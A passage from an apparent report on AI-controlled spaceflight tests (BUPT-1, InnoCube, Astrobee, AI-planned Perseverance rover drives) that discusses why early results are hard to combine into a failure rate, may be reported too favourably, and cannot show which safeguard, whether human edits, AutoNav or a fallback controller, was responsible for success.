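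The results are also hard to combine into one failure rate, because that requires the number of operating hours as well as failures. BUPT-1's four months contain about 2,900 hours, but its computers did not operate the whole time.

The teams also chose tasks where failure was tolerable. InnoCube could tumble safely, and Astrobee moved slowly inside a cabin. This was sensible for a first test. Success is a good reason to try something slightly harder, but it is not enough to justify letting a network dock a spacecraft with a crewed station, where a few seconds of bad commands could be fatal.

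Published accounts of flights probably also give too favourable a picture. Teams have more reason to write about successes than failures, and they often evaluate their own systems. For example, the two accounts of the AI-planned rover drives come from NASA and from the company that developed the model.

Even a clear success may not show which protection was responsible. Perseverance may have arrived safely because Claude's route was good, because engineers corrected it or because AutoNav avoided the remaining obstacles. To separate these effects, engineers would need to record how many points on the route they moved, which hazards the simulation found and how often AutoNav left the planned path. They could also compare Claude's unedited routes with human ones in simulation. Astrobee's failed docking is clearer evidence about a protection, because the robot exceeded its error limit and the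 usual controller took over.
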